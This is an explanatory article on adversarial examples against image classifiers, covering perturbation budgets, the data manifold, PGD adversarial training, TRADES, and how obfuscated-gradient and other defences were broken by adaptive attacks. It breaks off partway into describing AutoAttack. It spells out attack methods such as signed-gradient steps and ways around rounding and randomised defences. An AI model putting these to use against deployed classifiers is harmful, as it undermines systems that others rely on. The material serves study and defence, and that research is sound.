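# Adversarial training and its limits on inputs far from the training data

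## What is an adversarial example, and when is an input far from the training data?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, usually with a confidence score. To train one, developers show a neural network many labelled pictures and adjust its weights, the network's internal numbers, until its answers mostly match the labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify it. Adversarial training, among the most effective known defences, trains the model on inputs altered in this way. It protects the model best on inputs close to the training pictures and less well on inputs unlike them.

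The best-known adversarial example started as a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The result still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

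The discovery, and the name, came a year earlier from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that another network, AlexNet, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They could turn a whole row of unrelated pictures into "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every network they studied had this weakness, on every image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not a quirk of one training run. (Simpler classifiers had fallen to related tricks before: by 2004, researchers knew that spammers could defeat linear spam filters by padding their emails with innocent words.)

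### How to measure a small change

An image is a list x of pixel values with a correct label y, and the attacker changes it by adding a second list δ, called the perturbation. The two most common measures of the size of δ are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²). An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel value, but none by more than the limit. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in one pixel value or spread across many.

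The limit on the size of the perturbation δ is called the perturbation budget, ε, and the ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. An attack succeeds if it finds a point x + δ in the ball that the model doesn't label y. This counts as an error only if the true label is y throughout the ball. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), therefore relies on budgets that the field has chosen to be small enough to keep the true label unchanged.

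A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, wants a malicious program to be labelled harmless, and gains nothing if a harmless one is labelled malicious. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited", since real attackers need not stay within an ℓ∞ ball, but defend them because a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

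Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly after the attacks that the experimenters tried. Those attacks can miss points that fool the model, and checking every point in an input's ε-ball is intractable for networks of useful size. Published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the percentage of inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout their ε-balls, and a better attack can only lower it.

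Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within the budget, so it depends on which inputs are attacked. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, attack only images that the model classifies correctly. Under that convention, a model with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 54%, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

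Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets. The table gives the usual ℓ∞ budgets, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28 = 784 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing, 10 classes | 28 × 28 = 784 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
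| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

*Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced the clothing images as a drop-in replacement for the digits, with the same format and the same split into training and test sets. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still uses both datasets, each with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, alongside CIFAR-10.

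The budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). That paper also gave adversarial training its standard form, a search for the weights that do best against the worst perturbation in the ball. The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but an MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, and people can still read the digits easily after changes of about that size. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST because training with a larger budget reduced the model's accuracy too much. RobustBench uses the values in the table for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and adds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could use up that 0.5 by changing one colour value by half its range, or by changing all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each.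 Robust accuracies on different datasets or under different norms should not be ranked together, because they measure different things.

### Why invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each input number by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to numbers with positive weights and subtracts ε from numbers with negative weights. The opposite changes lower the score by the same amount, εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

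Suppose a linear classifier scores a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, using weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a perturbation changes each value by ε = 8/255. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but if the signs are chosen so that every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total shift is about 0.96. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far, even though both perturbations change every value by the same amount. If the image began with a score of 0.5, the chosen signs would lower it to −0.46, across the decision boundary, while random signs would leave it near 0.5.

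The factor of 55 is √n, which grows with the size of the image and is 388 for an ImageNet input of 150,528 numbers. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation does not grow with n, which is why intuitions from two or three dimensions are misleading here.

Experiments on MNIST show the same gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0% using tailored perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Their worst-case perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

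Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same method to work. The attacker uses the signs of the gradient, which measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, instead of the signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda's perturbation this way, in a single step. Such a crude method works often, which is good evidence for their account, though it does not rule out other causes. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Theorists are still studying why adversarial examples exist, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

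### The data manifold

A small colour picture can be encoded as a list of 3,072 numbers. A list picked at random almost always looks like television static, and pictures of things like frogs and lorries occupy a tiny part of the space of all such lists. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a set, called the data manifold, that has a much lower dimension than the space around it.

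For example, one small dataset contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains that only three things are thought to vary between pictures: two coordinates of the camera's position and one of the lighting. Moving the camera a little changes all the pixels together, in a way that depends on the geometry of the face. The possible pictures form a curved three-dimensional sheet inside a 4,096-dimensional space, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is three.

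Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet has between 26 and 43 intrinsic dimensions. Images also may not all lie on a single manifold, or smooth surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) measured each class separately in MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other datasets, found different dimensions for different classes, and concluded that a union of several manifolds describes images better than one.

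Even a low-dimensional manifold can be hard to cover, because the number of samples needed to learn it grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension. Roughly, if ten samples cover one direction of variation, three directions need a thousand samples and 26 directions need 10²⁶, which is more than any dataset will ever hold. Even a very large training set can therefore leave large parts of the manifold almost empty.

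### Three ways to be far from the data

People use "far from the training data" to describe three situations that have little in common. A classifier trained on MNIST can illustrate all three.

Nearly every MNIST image shows bright strokes on a black background. Give the classifier a neat 4 in dull grey strokes on a dark grey background. Anyone can read it, it belongs to one of the ten classes, and suppose that the classifier labels it correctly. This image lies on the data manifold, in a region where the training set has few examples or none. If small attacks succeed there, the region is what Zhang and colleagues call a blind spot. The grey 4 is not itself an adversarial example, since the model gets it right; the trouble starts when someone perturbs it. (Szegedy and colleagues had used "blind spots" more loosely, for the weaknesses of neural networks in general.)

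A digit classifier given an image of random static must still return one of its ten answers, even though static isn't a digit. Because static has no correct label, it can't be misclassified, so the definition of an adversarial example doesn't apply and robust accuracy has no meaning. One can reasonably want the classifier to have low confidence on such an input. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports an experiment that began with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise the probability of a chosen digit. MNIST models, including adversarially trained ones, classified the resulting images as each of the ten digits with 100% confidence, though a reader could almost make out a digit in only a few. ImageNet classifiers have the same fault. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes images evolved against three networks at once, which reached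 an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

An attacker might take an ordinary handwritten 3, which has hundreds of near-duplicates in the training set, and change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The result still reads as a 3, but it has a grey speckle that no pen would leave on paper. The perturbation moves the digit off the manifold, even though it started in a well-covered part of it. Some perturbations keep the digit on the manifold. For example, thickening a stroke or tilting it slightly also changes pixel values, but produces another plausible handwritten 3.

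The grey 4 and the static are unusual before anyone attacks them, so they are possible starting points for an attack. The speckle is a direction in which an attack moves the input. The starting point and the direction are independent, so an attacker can also add speckle to the grey 4. The common term "out-of-distribution input" means anything drawn from a different distribution than the training data. It covers both the grey 4 and the static, even though a model should refuse to answer on the static and should still classify the 4.

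### Nobody observes the manifold

Distance from the manifold is hard to measure in practice because researchers have only samples from the manifold and must infer the rest. Even estimates of its dimension vary widely. The 2025 survey applied eight estimators to the same 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. On the sculpted face, where the answer should be three, the estimates ran from 3.5 to 25.7. Shrinking MNIST images can also lower their estimated intrinsic dimension, according to *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024).

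An input's distance from the training data also depends on how it is measured. A handwritten 1 moved a few pixels to the right is still the same 1, but its strokes no longer overlap the old ones, so the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values is large. Zhang and colleagues judge that pixel distance works poorly because it does not follow the manifold. They instead compare features, the numbers a neural network computes internally before producing an answer, and average the distances to the nearest training images. The result may therefore change with the network used. Using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, they estimated the difference between CIFAR-10's test and training images as 0.571 with the features of an adversarially trained network and 0.143 with those of an ordinary one. They call the method a rough characterisation and say that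 the true divergence is not accessible.

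## How does adversarial training work?

In ordinary training, developers adjust a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. In adversarial training, developers alter a copy of each training picture to make the loss as large as possible, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that copy. They make new copies throughout training because the most damaging alteration changes as the weights change.

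### The objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

```
min over θ   E over (x, y) from D   [ max over δ in S   L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

In this formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on a picture x with correct label y, after a perturbation δ. S is the set of perturbations within the budget ε, so the maximum is the loss at the worst point in the ε-ball around x. Finding it amounts to attacking a network whose weights are fixed. E averages that worst loss over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution D. The outer minimum is the search for weights that make this average as small as possible, which amounts to training the network. Statisticians have used formulas of this shape since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

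If the worst-case loss is low enough, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For example, a cross-entropy below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the network assigns more than half the probability to the correct label. If the loss is below 0.69 at the worst point in the ball, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly.

Training on random perturbations takes much less computation but doesn't work, because random changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network with random noise that raised or lowered every pixel by ε, and their signed-gradient attack still fooled it 86.2% of the time. The attack fooled a network trained on attacked images 17.9% of the time.

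### One training step

Computing the maximum exactly is impractical for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps and returns to the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. In pseudocode, with step size α, K steps and learning rate η, training looks like this:

```
repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of training pictures x with labels y
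    x' = x + random noise, each value between -ε and +ε
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + α · sign(g)
        clip each value of x' to within ε of its value in x
        clip each value of x' to the legal range, 0 to 1
    θ = θ - η · (average gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to θ)
```

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01, and the random start moves it to 0.62. The first step raises it to 0.63 if the loss increases with the pixel's value, and otherwise lowers it to 0.61. After 18 upward steps it reaches 0.80, the edge of the ball, and clipping prevents it from rising further. Each step changes all the pixels in this way at once. After K steps, the perturbed picture replaces the original in an ordinary weight update, with the same label.

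Mądry and colleagues used these settings:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 2/255 |
| Steps K | 40 | 7 |
| Network | Two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters), then a layer of 1,024 units | A residual network, and a version with layers ten times as wide |

The steps add up to 0.4 on MNIST and 14/255 on CIFAR-10. Both totals exceed ε, so an attack that starts near the original picture can reach the edge of the ball. One random start per picture is enough during training, because each picture is used many times and gets a new start each time.

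PGD can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at neighbouring points but not the highest in the ball. The loss it finds is therefore only a lower bound on the true maximum, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other attacks that follow the gradient won't find much higher losses, though it doesn't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss that such attacks almost never reach.

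The network also has to be large enough. A straight line may be enough to separate two sets of points, but the boundary may have to bend a lot to stay outside a box around every point. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small MNIST network against PGD, it gave the same answer for every picture, although the same network reached good accuracy with ordinary training.

### Why the worst perturbation can be held fixed

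The worst perturbation changes when the weights change, but the pseudocode treats it as fixed when computing the weight update. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 justifies this. It concerns φ(θ), the largest loss in the ball for weights θ. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights, and exactly one perturbation reaches the maximum, then the gradient of φ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with that perturbation held fixed.

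For example, let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1. When θ is also between −1 and 1, the worst δ equals θ, so the worst loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 0.6 is 0.6. With δ fixed at 0.6, the loss becomes 0.6θ − 0.18, which also has a slope of 0.6. The slopes agree because the loss is flat in δ at its peak, so the small change in the worst δ as θ changes doesn't affect the loss to first order.

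Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because common components such as rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues consider the kinks harmless, since training practically never lands exactly on one. A bigger problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. To handle this, they apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an update can be misleading if PGD stops well short of the true maximum, and that people usually stop it early.

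Even when the attack is perfect, a training step can raise the worst-case loss if two perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gave a counterexample. In a simpler one, a model has two weights, a and b, both at zero, and the attacker has two perturbations. One gives a loss of 1 + 2a + b and the other gives 1 − a + b, so they tie at 1. A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient, (2, 1), changes a to −0.2 and b to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. A smaller step would also raise it, by less. Reducing b alone would have lowered both losses, but finding that out requires both gradients.

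Near-ties are probably not rare in practice, though exact ties may be, since PGD found many distant maxima with similar losses in the restart experiment. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that takes several worst perturbations into account. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth components and no batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a network's internal values). Plain PGD training still did better for more usual networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

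The evidence for the simple update is therefore mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily on both datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and relies on the method's good results against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### A linear classifier, where the maximum is exact

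Logistic regression has none of these difficulties with the attack. It gives the label +1 a probability that rises with a linear score, w·x + b. With labels y of +1 or −1, the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is the same as for any linear model, and it reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

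```
log(1 + exp( -[ y(w·x + b) - ε‖w‖₁ ] ))
```

with no need for a search. (Goodfellow and colleagues derived this case, but the formula they printed has the correct sign only for y = +1.)

Suppose that each example has eleven inputs. The first is strongly informative, with a value of 1 for the class +1 and −1 for the other class. The other ten are weakly informative, with values of 0.2 and −0.2 for the same classes. Let b = 0 and ε = 0.3, and start with all the weights at 1. The clean margin is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, so the model classifies every clean example correctly. By shifting each input by 0.3, an attacker can reduce the margin by 0.3 × 11 = 3.3, to −0.3, and so turn every example into an adversarial example.

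A step of ordinary training would raise all eleven weights, because all eleven inputs point to the right answer. A step of adversarial training raises the first weight in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and changes each of the others in proportion to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the first weight rises from 1 to about 1.40 and the others fall to about 0.94, which lifts the worst-case margin from −0.3 to about +0.04. Further steps shrink the ten weak weights towards zero, where they stay, because the attacker can take 0.3 from the margin for every unit of weight on an input that contributes only 0.2. The finished classifier uses only the first input and ignores the useful evidence in the other ten, because an attacker could reverse it. If the first weight were 1, the clean margin would be 1 and the worst-case margin 0.7.

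This resembles ℓ1 regularisation, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) notes the same resemblance to the lasso, the regression version of the technique, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Goodfellow and colleagues stress, however, that adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin, inside the loss, so the pressure on the weights fades once the margins are large, while an ℓ1 penalty continues to apply. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on the training set.

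In Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, only three of the 32 first-layer filters were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds that output zero for any pixel below a certain value, so an attacker could not change their output by brightening a pixel that stayed below it. Thresholding suits MNIST because its images are nearly black and white. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, the PGD attack made it misclassify every test image.

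### The cost, and a shortcut that can fail

Most of the computation in training goes into running the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. An ordinary update does this once, while an update with K steps of PGD does it K + 1 times, or 8 times for the CIFAR-10 settings above and 41 for MNIST. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) say in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, though they point to newer algorithms that remove most of the extra computation.

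Attacking in a single step of size ε, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda, reduces the computation to two forward-and-backward passes per update. They trained on an equal mixture of the loss on clean pictures and the loss on attacked pictures. This lowered the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested with the same single-step attack that they had used in training.

Mądry and colleagues also tested single-step training against PGD. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained with single-step attacks at ε = 8/255, correctly classified 95.1% of test pictures after a single-step attack but 0.0% after PGD. It correctly classified only 90.3% of the unaltered pictures, so the single-step attack had made the pictures easier to classify. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to "label leaking". A single-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn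 to recognise them, and these perturbations carry information about the correct label.

Single-step adversarial training can suddenly fail partway through, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high or even jumps, so a developer who checks only the single-step attack will miss the failure. A single step finds the worst point only if the loss is nearly linear across the ball, as it is for logistic regression. Once the loss curves sharply near the training images, the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless corner of the ball. The training loss is then low, and the weight updates don't correct the model's errors at dangerous points elsewhere in the ball. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply in this case because it lets the trainer ignore the attacker's reaction only if the attack has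 found the maximum. According to Mądry and colleagues, the loss is often close enough to linear for single-step training to be reasonable when the budget is small.

### TRADES

A model can fail on an attacked input in two ways. It may misclassify the picture before anyone touches it, or it may classify the picture correctly but have a decision boundary within ε of it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues call the rates of these failures the natural error and the boundary error, and robust error is their sum. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

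```
min over f   E [ L(f(x), y)  +  (1/λ) · max over x' in the ε-ball of x   L(f(x), f(x')) ]
```

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction from its prediction on the clean picture, and 1/λ sets the weight of this term. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero only if they are identical. The search again uses PGD, but it starts from the clean picture plus a little random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean picture itself.

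Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture and 0.6 at the worst point in the ball. Its loss under Mądry and colleagues' objective is −log 0.6 = 0.51. A second network that gave 0.6 everywhere in the ball would have the same loss, so their objective doesn't favor either one. In TRADES, the first network's loss is 0.105 for the clean picture plus 1/λ times a divergence of 0.226, while the second network's loss is 0.51 because its predictions don't diverge. With 1/λ = 1, the first network has the lower loss, at 0.33. With 1/λ = 6, its loss rises to 1.46, and the less confident but steadier second network has the lower loss.

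Changing 1/λ also trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy in real networks. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from about 27% to 51% and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of only 0.1, clean accuracy hardly changed.

They also give a theoretical example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates between stripes. A perfect classifier has no natural error but 100% robust error, while one that always predicts "positive" has 50% error with or without an attack. The example is less worrying than it looks because the true label changes inside every ε-ball, and the usual image budgets are meant to prevent that.

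Like standard adversarial training, TRADES has a min–max structure and replaces the number of errors with a smoother loss that gradient descent can reduce. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that the attacker and the trainer should not share this loss. They start again from the number of errors and derive a game in which the two sides optimise different quantities.

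### From the training set to everything else

The objective at the start of this section averages over the data distribution D, but developers have only a finite training set, so they average over that instead. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) call the average worst-case loss over the whole distribution the population robust risk, and the same average over the training examples the empirical robust risk. Training reduces the empirical risk, and developers hope that the population risk will fall too. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on finding better attacks inside the ball and neglected the difference between these two risks.

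An example with two training points on a line shows the difference. The point at −1 has a negative label, the point at +1 has a positive label, and ε = 0.3. The ε-balls are the intervals from −1.3 to −0.7 and from 0.7 to 1.3. The objective depends only on the classifier's output inside these two intervals.

Suppose one classifier switches from negative to positive at 0 and another switches at 0.6. Both are correct throughout both balls, and if they are confident enough there, both have an empirical robust risk close to zero. Suppose also that the two classes are equally common, with real positive inputs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and real negative inputs between −1.5 and −0.5. The classifier that switches at 0 withstands every attack within the budget. The one that switches at 0.6 misclassifies the positive inputs below 0.6, which are 5% of all inputs. It correctly classifies the positive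 inputs between 0.6 and 0.9, which are another 15%, but an attacker can push them across the boundary. Its clean accuracy is therefore 95% and its robust accuracy is 80%, even though it makes no errors on the training set.

An input at 0.8 is a blind spot for this second classifier. A third training point at 0.8 would have ruled the classifier out, because the ball around that point runs from 0.5 to 1.1 and contains the faulty boundary. Beyond the training points, a classifier could also switch back to negative at 1.5 without raising the training loss, and an input at 1.4 would then be classified correctly but easy to attack. These classifiers all have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the type of network and the way its weights are adjusted.

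A better attack during training would not close this gap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution of the min–max problem would secure only the training points. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, come close to such a solution. They replace PGD with a calculation that provably covers every perturbation in the ball, and can train networks that are provably robust on the training data. For new inputs, they guarantee only that the method will detect every adversarial example, and it may also flag harmless inputs.

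Population robust risk is also limited, because it refers to one fixed distribution. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter warn that people use machine learning on distributions other than the ones they train on. A network with a low population robust risk on bright white digits could still be easy to attack on grey ones.

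## Why is adversarial training counted among the most effective defences?

Most defences against adversarial examples have failed soon after someone attacked them seriously. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) counts more than 30 published defences that he has broken. Adversarial training has held up much better. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 correctly classified 45.8% of test images under their own 20-step PGD attack, and stronger attacks have since reduced that only to about 44%.

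### Defences that hide the gradient

PGD needs a gradient that leads towards points with a higher loss. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing those points, and it will then look robust in a PGD test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect and described three ways it happens.

The first is a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the network. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and still does if an attacker raises it to 0.53. The loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But if the attacker raises the pixel to 0.551, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the network receives 0.6. The images that fool the network are still in the ε-ball. To find them, Athalye and colleagues run the rounding step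 as usual when they compute the loss, but treat it as if it did nothing when they compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps.

Randomness can also hide the gradient. If a defence resizes each picture by a random amount, the gradient for one size may not help with the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, and ten draws were enough against one of the defences. The third way to hide the gradient is a long computation, such as a loop that cleans up the picture before classification. Gradients shrink to nothing or explode as they pass through it. An attacker can get around this by approximating the loop, or by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

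Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
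| Encoding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Detecting attacks from distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Compressing or reassembling the picture | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the picture to a more probable one | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
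| Defense-GAN, which replaces the picture with a generated one | MNIST, normalised ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| A faster variant of adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The last two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what their inventors had claimed. The claim for the faster variant was weak, because ordinary adversarial training scores over 70% at the same budget of 0.015.

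PGD training changes only the network's weights, without adding rounding, randomness or a clean-up loop, so an attacker can still compute a useful gradient. Gradient attacks fooled the network on about half the test images, but no more often than Mądry and colleagues had reported. Their evaluation also included the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for detecting a hidden gradient. For example, many-step attacks should do better than single-step ones, white-box attacks should do better than black-box ones, and an attack that can change the image by any amount should always succeed.

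Adversarial training can still hide gradients if the attack used in training is weak, as happens when single-step training overfits. The pixel-encoding defence had the same problem. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and claimed 80% robust accuracy, but the attack they trained against worked poorly on the encoding. Athalye and colleagues reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

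### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no one tested new defences this way in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all the defences had already passed an adaptive test. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

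Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the ones the defences had survived. Many of the earlier attacks had maximised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have produced a misclassified image. Against several defences that also try to detect adversarial examples, they picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the network's internal features for the two matched. They also found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. No single attack worked on every defence, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

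Peer review has not reliably caught the failures. The defence in Carlini's 2024 article had a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That is impossible, because an attacker with this budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, and a classifier that gives the same answer for ten equally common digits is right only 10% of the time. Carlini reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of its test code. Its inventors revised it twice, and each time he broke it with another one-line change.

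### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Hand-designed attacks take a lot of time and are hard to compare. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, which has a weakness. If a developer multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, its answers don't change, but the probability of the top class can round to exactly 1 and leave a gradient of zero. The second attack uses a loss that this can't affect:

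```
loss = -(score of correct class - best score among the others)
        / (highest score - third-highest score)
```

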